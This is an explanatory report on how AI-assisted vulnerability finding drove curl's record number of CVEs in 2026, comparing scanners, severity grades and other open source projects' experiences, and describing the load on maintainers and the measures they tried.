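Aisle's staff contributed a lot to finding the 35 vulnerabilities. Stenberg credits "a team of skilled humans" along with the tool, and Aisle's employees have written several dozen changes to curl themselves. The total therefore reflects what a company can achieve with specialists, its own software and a year of cooperation with the maintainers. It doesn't measure how accurate the software is when someone runs it without that help.

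### Did Aisle find six flaws after OpenAI and Anthropic found none?

Aisle's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) makes a stronger claim about late August, summing up the result as "six to zero". It quotes a 24 August post in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos "can't find any more" and that Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle then scanned curl, and a day later Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Six of Aisle's findings became published vulnerabilities in the September release, all rated LOW.

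The main facts in this account hold up, although it comes from a vendor and the post ends with an offer to scan the reader's code. Fort lists the six CVE numbers. Stenberg confirms that the project published ten CVEs with that release, which matches Fort's statement that the number waiting had risen from three to ten, six of them from Aisle. In his email of 5 September, Stenberg linked to Fort's post without disputing it. Fort's account is also supported by the fact that Stenberg had published the other tools' result before Aisle's scan, and that curl's maintainers decided what counted as a vulnerability.

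The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because Mythos and Codex Security were searching code that the team had already repaired with their help. Mythos had found a vulnerability in May, and Codex Security was one of the tools behind the hundreds of earlier fixes. By August, neither was finding anything new. Aisle had also checked the code before, but it had since made what it calls important improvements to its product. A fair comparison would have run all the tools on the same unrepaired code with the same budget.

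The number 29 is also hard to interpret. Fort presents the six vulnerabilities as part of the 29 reports, which would make the confirmed rate 21%. But he also writes that Aisle reported three of the six on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had posted the score. Perhaps Stenberg had seen a list before Aisle filed the individual reports.

According to Aisle's customer story, one of the 29 was a false positive and 22 were valid low-level bugs, in addition to the six vulnerabilities. If so, 28 of the 29, or 97%, pointed to a real defect. On 5 September, however, the team already knew that its queue, mostly from Aisle, contained more vulnerabilities. Some of the supposed low-level bugs may therefore have become CVEs in October, in which case the count of six vulnerabilities is too low.

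Aisle's scan also seems to have missed the HIGH flaw that Tong reported on 15 September. The flaw was in the release of 2 September, so it was almost certainly in the code that Aisle had scanned about a week before that release.

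## How many vulnerabilities came out of it, and how serious are they?

Between January and October 2026, curl published 69 vulnerabilities, and on 5 December another 19 were waiting for the release planned for 9 December. In the previous four years combined, curl had published 59. The team graded only one of the 69 above MEDIUM.

### The count by release

| Release | Date in 2026 | CVEs for curl | Total since 2000 |
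|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | 7 January | 6 | 176 |
| 8.19.0 | 11 March | 4 | 180 |
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 | 188 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 206 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 | 215 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 | 239 |
| 8.24.0 | due 9 December | 19 pending | 258 |

The project announced ten CVEs with the September release, but one was for wcurl, a small companion tool whose CVEs curl counts separately. An outside tally, stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl*, also lists 69 CVEs for 2026, compared with nine for 2025.

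The previous record for vulnerabilities published in a year was 24, set in 2016. *More views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025) attributes that peak partly to a security audit. The first four releases of 2026 had together passed that total by June, and the October release alone included 24. A week before that release, Stenberg still expected 22 (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). If all 19 pending CVEs come out in December, about a third of all curl's published vulnerabilities will date from 2026.

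Stenberg kept raising his forecast for 2026. Around 22 April he thought the year's total might be closer to 50. At curl up, the project's meeting in late May, the estimate was 55, and in a blog post on 26 May it was at least 60. By 12 June he projected more than 70. He also said the first half of 2026 would beat 2023 to 2025 combined, but it fell slightly short, with 36 against about 38 by curl's numbering. On 18 September Stenberg (2026) counted 45 published and at least 20 on the way, and wondered whether the year would end below 80. The total now looks likely to be 88.

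Most of these forecasts roughly extend the pace so far. For example, 18 CVEs by the end of April is a pace of about 55 a year, and 36 by the end of June is a pace of 72. The April forecast also matches Bloomberg's projection of 325 reports with a confirmed rate of 15–16%, which gives about 50 vulnerabilities. Both the report count and the confirmed rate turned out too low, but the rate made more of a difference than it first seemed. Without January's six CVEs, which date from 2025, and the five from Anthropic's batch of 45, the year's total falls from 88 to 77. That is about a fifth of the 370 to 400 separate submissions, slightly more than the incomplete lists of pending CVEs suggested.

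### Where the figure of 81 comes from

Writing on 17 November about two AI-made rewrites of curl in Rust, Stenberg said the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026. That doesn't seem to match the table, because he had counted 18 pending CVEs three days earlier, and 69 plus 18 is 87.

The six missing vulnerabilities are almost certainly those from the January release. All six have CVE numbers that begin with 2025, and on 27 December 2025 Stenberg had already counted five of them as confirmed. Without them, the 63 published and 18 pending vulnerabilities add up to 81. The year's total is therefore 88 by date of publication and 82 by date of confirmation.

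### One HIGH flaw in 69

In May, Stenberg said that almost nobody was finding terrible vulnerabilities in curl, which he called a good trend. Every vulnerability from the previous few years had been rated LOW or MEDIUM, and the last one rated HIGH dated from October 2023.

curl's list of its most serious flaws shows how much this has changed over the long run. Of the first 90 vulnerabilities, published up to June 2019, the team graded 40 as HIGH or CRITICAL. Of the 149 since then, it graded three as HIGH and none as CRITICAL. The code may have become safer, but the team may also have become stricter in its grading or more willing to publish minor problems.

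The newest of the three is CVE-2026-92392, the flaw in HTTP/2 uploads that Luna Tong of Anthropic reported on 15 September. The project fixed it on 14 October, two weeks before the planned date of its next release.

libcurl went on using released memory because of a leftover pointer, a note of where something is in memory. HTTP/2 lets several transfers share one connection, so libcurl keeps a separate record for each. When a server broke off an upload in a certain way, libcurl ended the transfer correctly but kept a pointer to its record, and followed it during the final clean-up.

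Tong's report included a working demonstration, which showed that an attacker could run code this way. The team still chose HIGH over CRITICAL because the attack depends on many conditions, and Stenberg wrote that the victim would need "a long series of bad luck". The attacker needs a malicious server with a valid certificate and an upload of the right size, and must know the victim's processor and correctly predict the memory layout. That layout varies with the operating system, the application and the other libraries in use. Even when all these conditions are met, there is very little room for the attacker's own data.

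This is reassuring for a varied collection of servers and laptops, but it may be less so for a product with millions of identical copies, because their memory layouts would differ much less.

To make such mistakes less likely, the project has spent the last few years replacing internal pointers with identification numbers. libcurl looks up the number each time it needs the record. This is slightly slower, but if the number no longer belongs to any transfer, the lookup finds no record.

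### The same flaws on another scale

curl's 2026 flaws look much more serious in general vulnerability databases. According to stack.watch, their average score under CVSS, the formula that curl's team rejects, was 7.6 out of 10, up from 5.8 in 2025. The "High" rating starts at 7.0.

An extreme case is CVE-2026-10536, one of the 14 flaws that curl graded LOW in June. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 9.8, or "Critical", in *CVE-2026-10536* (2026). The flaw is another case of libcurl using memory it has already released. But according to curl's *CVE-2026-10536*, it occurs only if the application uses one of the "extremely rarely used" options for HTTP/2 dependencies, an outdated way of telling a server which transfers matter most. The application also has to reset the transfer and then close it. With a debug version of libcurl, the program would stop.

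curl's grade is more convincing here, because a score of 9.8 suggests that attackers could use the flaw against ordinary users of libcurl, and hardly any of them are exposed. Still, the team is grading its own product, and Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, acknowledges that it can't take users' circumstances into account because it doesn't know them. A user who depends on a rare option may reasonably see the flaw as more serious.

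### Combinations that nobody uses

CVE-2026-10536 illustrates Stenberg's complaint about AI models that try option combinations nobody is likely to use. By September, libcurl had 312 options for a single transfer, which makes about 48,000 possible pairs and five million sets of three, without counting different option values or call orders.

curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes another LOW flaw that needs an unusual combination. The application must enable server push, a feature that lets a server send files nobody has asked for. It must also let several transfers share their connections. Then a server has to push something over HTTP/2, and the application has to accept it. The project plans to remove support for server push altogether, as it did with HTTP/2 dependencies in June.

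Stenberg argues that publishing such flaws makes work for everyone without protecting anyone. Each CVE sets off checks, patches and updates at organisations all over the world. With about thirty billion installations, this adds up to a lot of work, though little of it falls on the curl project. The team informally grades problems it considers too remote to justify this work as "lower than LOW" and assigns them no CVE.

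The weak point in this argument is the claim that nobody uses a given combination of options. Most users of libcurl never tell the project that they use it, let alone which options they set. The team can be sure only when a combination fails every time, because then no working program can depend on it.

The team also can't dismiss a true vulnerability, because the reporter can appeal and someone else can assign the CVE. The first appeal since curl began assigning its own CVEs came in February 2026, when a reporter took a rejected finding to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE system.

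The finding concerned certificates, which prove a website's identity. A certificate for *.example.com covers names such as www.example.com, but curl also accepted it for .example.com, with nothing before the dot. This was a real bug, and the project had fixed it on 8 December 2025. But the internet's normal address system doesn't allow names that begin with a dot, so an attacker would usually need control over the victim's machine or local settings to make curl connect to one.

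MITRE asked the project for its reasons in February, on 28 May and again on 15 June, and Stenberg sent much the same answer each time. On 24 June MITRE agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability. The decision shows that the team has some room to reject far-fetched findings. The team couldn't reject a flaw like CVE-2026-18924 as far-fetched, because a remote server can trigger it in at least some applications.

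### What the flaws say about the code

Most of the flaws were old, as was already usual for curl. Before AI findings arrived in large numbers, the average age of a flaw at discovery was about eight years. The median had fallen from around seven years to about six by July 2025.

Two of the 2026 flaws date from version 7.7, released in March 2001. curl's record for CVE-2026-3784, published on 11 March 2026, shows that the flaw was then within days of being 25 years old. The other, CVE-2026-8932, was published in June. curl graded it LOW, while sec-certs' *CVE-2026-8932* (2026), an entry in another database, rates it "High".

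Both are mistakes in how libcurl reuses connections, like the SSH problem in the Mythos log. If libcurl doesn't check a setting when deciding whether an open connection suits a new transfer, it can send the transfer over a connection that belongs to a different user or was set up with different credentials. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for decades because most programs use the same settings throughout.

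Mistakes of this kind are much more common than memory errors among the 2026 findings. Of the 18 flaws Stenberg listed for the June release, at least seven let a connection, a login or other information from one transfer carry over into another, while only three were memory errors.

For the year as a whole, Stenberg attributed 14 of the 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, or 17%, to mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would most likely have prevented. Such a language checks or restricts how a program uses memory, but it can't stop the program from sending a password to the wrong server. Stenberg pointed out that a curl written in Rust would still have had the other 67 vulnerabilities.

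That share counts every flaw equally. All three HIGH flaws since mid-2019, including the one from October 2026, are in curl's list of C mistakes. Switching languages would have removed only a sixth of the year's vulnerabilities, but probably the worst of them.

### Is the supply of old flaws running out?

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposed two signs that tools are close to finding every bug. The age of newly reported vulnerabilities should drop towards zero, because only recent mistakes would be left to find, and the number of bug fixes should fall, perhaps after an initial rise. At the end of April, he saw neither happening in curl and concluded that it was not close to having no bugs. He also warned that data from one project makes for very weak statistics.

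The later figures look similar. Nine of the October flaws, including the HIGH one, had been in the code for about eleven years on average, according to the versions in curl's vulnerability data. One dated from 2003 and another from 2005. Joshua Rogers of Aisle found at least six of the nine, so their ages may reflect where he was looking, but they don't suggest that newly found flaws are getting younger. The HIGH flaw was one of the most recent and entered the code in early 2025.

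A curl table of the known flaws in each version also shows that 58 of the 63 vulnerabilities published from March to October were already present in the January release. The other five seem to date from the June release. People will probably find more flaws introduced in 2026, since they have had less time to search the new code.

Bug fixes haven't slowed down either. The project made between four and seven a day in every release cycle that ended between January and October, with the highest rate, 6.7 a day, in the six weeks before the October release. In November, Stenberg counted a little over 200 fixes in just over three weeks, or about nine a day.

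Neither measure shows how many flaws are left. The number of fixes also depends on how many people are working on curl, and in 2026 the project merged code from more authors than in any earlier year. The age of new finds can stay high while the supply shrinks, because each better tool uncovers old mistakes that previous ones missed. By August, Mythos and Codex Security had stopped finding anything new in curl, but Aisle's improved scanner was still finding new flaws. A clear fall in both measures would be good evidence that few old flaws remain, but without one it's hard to tell how many are left.

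The team confirmed new vulnerabilities more slowly late in the year. On 14 November, 18 were waiting for the December release, and on 5 December Stenberg counted only one more. But by then the team had raised its requirements for a LOW severity rating, and it had not yet looked at the 25 findings it had just received from Anthropic's scanner.

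## Do other open source projects see the same?

Nearly every project that has published figures for 2026 received far more security reports than before. Fewer saw report quality improve as it did at curl, and some still reject almost every report they get.

Stenberg's own evidence is the Mastodon poll of April 2026. The list he published from it names 27 projects besides curl whose members confirmed the trend, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git, Django, Python and glibc.

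The poll is good evidence that curl isn't a special case, but it can't show what share of projects see the trend. People answered if they followed Stenberg, noticed the question and had something to tell. Maintainers who received few reports, or still received mostly slop, had less reason to reply, and the list contains only confirmations. The projects also resemble curl. About two thirds are written largely in C or C++, and many deal with network connections or encryption. One of them, wolfSSL, is made by Stenberg's employer.

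### Projects with good reports

Security reports rose more steeply for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, than for curl. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, gave figures in a comment that Willison quoted on 3 April. The kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, around ten a week over the last year, and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. Tarreau attributed all of the rise to ten a week to slop, but wrote that most of the new reports were correct.

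Another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, dated the change to about the same time as Stenberg did. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched", he said in March, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*.

Neither of them gave a confirmed rate, and a "correct" report need not describe a vulnerability. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's guidance, Tarreau (2026) wrote that most of the security reports behind the increase should have been regular bug reports. curl has the same problem. Many of the kernel reports are also duplicates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said in May that the duplicates had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". The number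 of distinct flaws must therefore have risen less than the number of reports.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the number of security bugs fixed in Firefox rather than the number of reports received. Developers fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla found most of the April bugs through its own searches with AI. Outsiders reported 41, more than the total fixed in a typical month of 2025.

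The best figure for a confirmed rate at Firefox comes from early 2026, when 22 of Anthropic's 112 reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from that work. Roughly nine in ten reports therefore probably described a real defect, close to the 91% for the November scan of curl.

Firefox's flaws look much more serious than curl's. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs that Mythos found for one April release as high severity, whereas curl's team gave that rating to one of 69 vulnerabilities. Part of the difference comes from the rating scales, because Mozilla bases a high rating on the kind of crash a bug causes and generally doesn't test whether an attacker could exploit it.

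Python's maintainers seem to have had a similar experience to curl's, though fewer numbers have been published. hugovk (2026), in *Security*, describes a huge increase in reports and expects about 65 CVEs for the year, up from just over 20 in 2025. The team closes many reports as ordinary bugs and many others as neither bugs nor vulnerabilities.

### Projects that still reject most reports

The clearest counterexample is Directus, a program for managing databases and website content. *AI is straining vulnerability disclosure for maintainers* (van Zanten, 2026) counts 39 reports to the project in 2025, 14 of which (36%) it published as vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026 it received 230 and published 11, about 5%. Around 40% of new reports since February were duplicates, a label the team hadn't used in the previous four years.

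The rate of real findings rose even at Directus, from 14 in a year to 11 in half a year, but the number of bad reports grew much faster. Even without duplicates, the published share would be only about 8%.

*Addressing AI-slop in security reports* (ppkarwasz, 2026), by the maintainer Piotr Karwasz, covers Log4j, a widely used Java library for recording what a program does. He counted 32 reports from July 2024 to November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. Another 50 arrived through a bug bounty from December to February. He thought perhaps one in twenty described even a minor legitimate issue. This doesn't contradict Stenberg's account, because curl's reports were poor in January too.

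Log4j belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees well over a hundred projects and publishes a monthly count of security reports for all of them. *Security Team* (2026), the foundation's minutes, records 739 reports for May 2026, compared with an average of about 95 a month in the second half of 2025. Reports to the web server httpd, one of the projects on Stenberg's list, rose from five in October to 47 in May.

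The Apache Software Foundation hasn't published a confirmed rate, but its comments are much less positive than Stenberg's. In May its security team noted that new reporters were sending large batches of reports, most of which looked invalid. In September the foundation wrote in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) that some AI-generated reports were helpful and "Many are not". It was much more positive about its own August scans of 230 repositories with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which produced few false positives after the projects had written down what they considered a threat. The quality of incoming reports therefore depends a lot on who runs the tools and what they know about the project.

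The evidence from Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, is mixed. In *HackerOne Signal requirement*, the project complained that most reports were low-quality after it received more than 30 between 15 December and 15 January. But in the LinkedIn discussion that Elektroniktidningen covered, a Node.js maintainer supported Stenberg's account that reports had improved. OpenJS Foundation (2026), the project's parent organisation, counts 65 reports to Node.js in March and 352 in the two years before April.

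The foundation has no confirmed rate for Node.js, but says that two of its other projects, Express and Lodash, reject 70–90% of reports. The 10–30% they accept is in line with curl's 15–16%. Stenberg sees curl's rate as a sign of recovery, but the foundation takes its projects' similar rates as a sign of noise. Both could be right, because many of the reports that curl doesn't confirm still identify real bugs, whereas the foundation describes its rejected reports as invalid.

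| Recipient | Earlier reports per month | Reports per month in the surge | Accepted during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 15 (2025) | about 30 (spring 2026) | 15–16% as vulnerabilities, 43% as bugs |
| Linux kernel | about 43 (the year before) | 150–300 (early 2026) | "most" correct, including ordinary bugs |
| Node.js | 15 (two years to March 2026) | 65 (March 2026) | no figure |
| Apache, all projects | 95 (second half of 2025) | 739 (May 2026) | no figure |
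| Log4j | 2 (July 2024 to November 2025) | 17 (December to February) | perhaps 5%, including minor issues |
| Directus | 3 (2025) | 38 (first half of 2026) | 5% as vulnerabilities |

curl had the smallest increase in the table, partly because its reports had already doubled in 2025. Maintainers are also more likely to publish numbers when the numbers are startling, so the other rows probably exaggerate what an average project went through.

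The projects with good reports are mostly written in C and C++, and those with bad ones mostly in Java and JavaScript or its relatives. This is possibly because a tool can often prove a memory error in C by making the program crash. In a web application, whether something is a flaw often depends on who is supposed to have access to what, which may not be clear from the code. This explanation is a guess from a handful of projects, and Stenberg's list also includes Django and urllib3, which are written in Python.

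CVE Program (2026) polled a broader group, hundreds of people who handle vulnerabilities, at an online forum on 30 July. Most of those who commented said they were getting many more reports and that a smaller share were useful. Several said that obvious slop was disappearing, but that wrong reports now looked professional. A few had seen the useful share rise, and the summary suggests that they had better filters. Like Stenberg's poll, this one reached only people who chose to take part, and many of them work for companies rather than open source projects.

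### The Internet Bug Bounty stops paying

In spring 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, which had once set curl's rewards, stopped accepting new submissions. It had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, citing InfoWorld, reports HackerOne's explanation that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and in more software, which had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them.

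curl had ended its own bounty for a different reason, because too many reports were worthless. HackerOne's statement supports Stenberg's view that real findings were increasing across open source, though it contains no count of them. Money may also have played a part, since more valid findings would cost the programme's sponsors more. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, found that at least one researcher with an older report was paid at a drastically lower rate, with rewards for critical flaws down by more than 75%.

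The pause also ended the rewards at Node.js. The project explained in *Discontinuing security bug bounties* that it hadn't made the decision and had no budget of its own for a bounty.

### Why the national count says little about one project

The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws from January to 27 July 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, which was a record year. At a constant rate, the 2026 total would be about 79,000, at most three quarters more than in 2025. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes the year as on pace to roughly double the 2025 tally. Forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected about 66,000 flaws in 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

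curl had published 36 vulnerabilities by then, fewer than one in a thousand of the total. Big companies contribute far more. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, and Microsoft disclosed 642 that month. Google fixed 433 in one update of its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, but its own staff had found 401 of them. The national count can therefore rise steeply without any extra reports from outsiders.

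The numbers also depend on what each organisation counts as one flaw. Linux releases now fix nearly 2,000 CVEs each, up from about 500, according to TechSpot (2026). The kernel's policy, quoted in the forum thread *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, is to "assign CVE numbers to any bugfix" its team identifies, because almost any bug might be exploitable. Mozilla groups the flaws it finds itself under shared CVEs, and in one Firefox release a single CVE covered 154 bugs.

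Some of the growth comes from organisations that have only recently started assigning CVEs. The OpenJS Foundation, for example, published three in the second half of 2025, when it was getting started, and 49 in the first half of 2026. Rejected reports don't appear in the database. Directus received 230 reports in half a year, and only 11 could have added to the CVE count.

### How typical is curl?

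curl is probably a fair example of the rise in volume, and may even understate it. Its experience of quality is likely to be better than average, at least for 2026.

Curl has been tested extensively, so new searches should turn up fewer serious flaws and more trivial ones than they would in neglected code. This lowers both the share of reports that curl confirms and the severity of the flaws found. A less tested project could get a larger share of valid reports from equally careful people.

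curl's fame brings it more reports of every kind. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found in March that slop was mainly hitting the most popular projects, while maintainers of smaller ones feared they would be next. So curl probably had a worse 2025 than most projects. In 2026 its fame also attracted specialists from Aisle, Anthropic and Trail of Bits, who had good reasons to show what their tools could do on well-known software. An ordinary project can't expect that much expert attention, so the contrast between the two years was probably sharper for curl than it would be elsewhere.

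By spring, however, reporters were looking well beyond famous projects. According to Cyber Daily (2026), GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli said that the numbers of reporters and targeted projects had both more than doubled, and that no project received more than about 7% of the reports. By June, Anthropic alone had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open source projects, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026).

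curl is prominent in discussions of this subject because it publishes its data and few other projects release comparable figures. This openness may also improve the reports it receives, because reporters can give curl's published verdicts and rules to an AI model. Apache's staff found that such background information drastically reduced false positives in their own scans. Projects without such documents will probably see more mistaken claims.

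Stenberg's prominence makes the supporting evidence look more independent than it is. In one April week, according to his weekly email, his interviews led to coverage by The Register, the American broadcaster NPR and Elektroniktidningen. The maintainers who backed him in Elektroniktidningen had replied to his LinkedIn post, and those on the Mastodon list had answered his question. Both groups saw his description of the trend before giving their own, which would tend to encourage agreement. The Apache and Directus figures come from those organisations' own records and support him much more on volume than on quality.

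## What does the load cost the maintainers, and what have they tried?

The better reports of 2026 made more work for curl's maintainers than the invented ones had. Stenberg called the combination of high volume and high quality a "much harder" challenge. The security team tried a series of measures to reduce the load, but most of the relief lasted only weeks.

### Why an accurate report takes longer

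In 2025, an expert could spend hours refuting a false report, but the team could then close it with no further work.

An accurate report can't be closed that way. The team may see within minutes, by running the reproducer, that curl misbehaves, but they still have to work out whether an attacker could exploit the fault, which is what AI-written reports most often get wrong. Stenberg says this can take several people days to decide.

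Somebody has to fix even a harmless defect, since curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the project to fixing all known bugs. A vulnerability takes much more work. In May, Stenberg listed his tasks: checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the mistake entered the code, writing a detailed advisory, and discussing all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team.

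The project also maintains three older versions of curl, under the name Rock-solid curl, for users who want security fixes without other changes. Every vulnerability that affects those versions needs a fix there too. Stenberg counted 55 separate patches to the older versions for the 24 vulnerabilities in the October release, and 43 for the 19 pending in December. That is a little over two patches per vulnerability, in addition to the main fix.

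Publishing vulnerabilities also brings in new reports. Stenberg writes that as soon as the project announces a set of CVEs, an "army of AI-using researchers" gives the fixes to their models and looks for similar mistakes or for gaps in the fixes.

### Fifty hours a week, under one assumption

curl doesn't seem to have published a measured average of the time a report takes. The best starting point is the July 2025 figure from Stenberg, three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. That is between 1.5 and 12 hours of the team's time, and the middle of both ranges gives about six.

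Six hours per report is therefore an assumption. In mid-April 2026, the team received a report every 20 hours, or 8.4 a week, which at six hours each would take about 50 hours of work. The table shows how much this total depends on the assumption.

| Rate of reports | Weekly hours at 1.5 per report | At 6 per report | At 12 per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 48 hours (2025 average) | 5 | 21 | 42 |
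| One every 20 hours (April 2026) | 13 | 50 | 101 |
| Ten a day (a spell in October 2026) | 105 | 420 | 840 |

The team can't have spent six hours on each of the October reports during the week they arrived. It must have dealt with many of them much faster or left them waiting, and probably did both.

Six hours per report may be too low an estimate for the spring. In late May, slightly more than one report arrived per day, and Stenberg spent almost all of his working time on them. If he worked 50 hours a week, he alone spent six or seven hours on each report. That time included fixes and advisories, whereas the 2025 figures come from a period when the team rejected about 19 of every 20 reports and so rarely reached those steps. If 15% of reports are confirmed, the April pace produces 1.3 vulnerabilities a week, so every ten hours of work per vulnerability after confirmation would add 13 hours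 to the weekly total.

The work also falls on people who don't have enough time for it. If Stenberg took part in every assessment in April and the other six members shared the rest equally, each of the six would have needed about six hours a week. In 2025 Stenberg wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for all their curl work.

### What it did to the people

Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, all day and then a few more hours late at night, though nobody counts the hours. In his blog post of 26 May, he advised others not to copy this schedule. Reports were still arriving by then, and he was working more than ever before.

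For the first time, his wife told him she was concerned about how much he worked. Other people asked how he and the team were coping. He was also worried about his teammates, and thought he might soon have to cut his hours to get some relief.

He described the pressure as mainly mental. The maintainers could ignore every report, but they feel responsible for software that runs on devices all over the world. If they work more slowly than the reports arrive, the backlog grows, and any unread report might describe a serious flaw.

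The team can't easily recruit more people. On the blog page *curl 8.23.0* in October, Stenberg described membership as voluntary and unpaid, though support contracts pay for some maintainers to work on curl full time. New members join by invitation and need a record in the project and an excellent knowledge of the protocols. Some people decline because it is "a lot of mostly thankless work". Daniel Gustafsson had just stepped down, leaving six members. Stenberg mentioned this in his weekly email but gave no reason, so it may have had nothing to do with the load.

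Other work on curl suffered, though it didn't stop. In November Stenberg called it a challenge to make room for developing curl amid all the reports. Contributors still made 476 commits (individual code changes) in the six weeks before the October release, about eleven a day. In the ten weeks before that, which included the July break, they made between seven and eight a day. Some of the autumn commits were security fixes, but others made curl faster at tasks such as reading web addresses.

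### Ending the bounty

The maintainers' first measure was to stop paying for reports. Stenberg announced this in January, hoping to remove the incentive for made-up reports, which were wearing the team down. He also complained that many reporters seemed more interested in finding faults in curl than in improving it. They would argue at length that their finding was critical but wouldn't help fix it.

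By then the bounty had paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, so ending it risked losing some skilled researchers. People had often suggested charging reporters a small fee instead. Stenberg rejected this because handling payments from many countries, along with refunds and complaints, would create more work, and because a fee would also deter people with real findings.

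Bounty money can't have been the only reason for curl's trouble. HackerOne's comparison for the project showed that reports to other open source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same four quarters. Stenberg still suspected money was a big part of the explanation.

Removing the reward reduced the load for about a month at most. The people who sent accurate reports from March onwards evidently didn't need a reward.

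### To GitHub and back

The team moved its intake to GitHub at the same time, partly to make the change obvious and partly because it thought it no longer needed HackerOne. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake because GitHub's system for private reports lacked features the team relied on. Volume wasn't the problem, since few reports arrived that month.

GitHub emailed the maintainers the full text of each private report, and they couldn't turn this off, even though email isn't secure end to end. They also had nowhere to discuss a report without the reporter seeing it.

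The other main problem was that GitHub offered no way to make rejected private reports public, and curl publishes those as well as confirmed ones. GitHub also had no labels for private reports, so the team couldn't mark slop and count it later. Handling everything by email would have been worse, since the team loses track of emailed reports.

On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne without the bounty. Leaving and returning took some effort and confused reporters, but had little lasting effect on the load.

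### A month without reports

By June the team had been under what Stenberg called "huge pressure" for about four months, and he announced that the team would take no vulnerability reports in July, a break he named the "summer of bliss". GitHub stayed open for ordinary bugs and proposed changes, and customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for whatever might have piled up by August.

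On the third day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email how good it was to be rid of the "constant nagging feeling" of reports waiting in the queue, and within days his colleagues told him they felt the same. They reviewed proposed changes that had been waiting, returned to neglected parts of the code, filled gaps in the documentation and took time off. Ordinary issues piled up on GitHub, but the team soon brought the number back to normal.

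After the break ended, Stenberg thought taking it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and he expected to do it again. He couldn't recall any negative comments. Several other open source projects had also taken a break.

In the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)*, one poster called the plan a terrible idea, especially with two weeks' notice. The poster argued that attackers now knew curl would get no patches in July and could start looking for flaws. The poster also objected that the project would release a version with new code about a week before the break.

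The break caused little delay for minor flaws. In a normal summer, the fix for a minor flaw reported on 1 July would have come out on 19 August, eight weeks after the June release. With the break, it could come out on 2 September. For a serious flaw, the team can bring a release forward, and the break could have delayed that release by as much as 33 days.

Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so the break helped them only if an honest researcher had found the same flaw and had to wait to report it. This is more plausible than it used to be, because different people now often find the same problems with AI tools. Stenberg said in August that he didn't yet know whether the break had given attackers an advantage, but that he would be surprised if it had.

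The rules of the CVE system were another obstacle. An organisation that assigns its own CVEs must respond within 72 hours about some critical vulnerabilities, and the team received a clear reminder of this before the break. Stenberg answered that curl could ignore reports anyway. At worst, the organisation above curl in the CVE system could assign an emergency CVE number, which it never had to do. The risk was small because the team had never graded a curl vulnerability CRITICAL, but an emergency number wouldn't have fixed the vulnerability.

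The rest didn't reduce the number of reports for long. August was quiet, but in October Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project kept "getting hammered" and that he saw no real sign the wave would end soon. By then he had taken another week off, without opening his laptop, though he kept up with most of his email on his phone.

### A shorter cycle and a higher bar

Because of the HIGH-severity flaw reported in September, Stenberg and his colleagues brought the next release forward by about two weeks. This protected users but increased the team's load, since it had six weeks instead of eight to prepare a record number of fixes and advisories. To finish in time, the team stopped assessing other reports for a few days before the release. Two days after the release, it already had five more confirmed vulnerabilities to work on.

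Raising the requirements for a LOW grade saves the team some work. The team still has to assess a far-fetched finding and, if it is a real bug, fix it, but the finding no longer needs an advisory, a CVE or patches to older versions. Curl's users also avoid the work that each CVE causes them. In the November batch from Anthropic's scanner, for example, 41 findings needed a fix, but only five also needed an advisory, a CVE and patches to older versions. Stenberg imported the batch over several days to reduce the impact on the team.

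### Minor flaws in public

The team made its biggest change on 26 October, after the period of about ten reports a day, when it began handling all LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in public on GitHub. HIGH and CRITICAL flaws stay private until a fix is ready. Stenberg called the change a step in a survival strategy and said it might not be the last.

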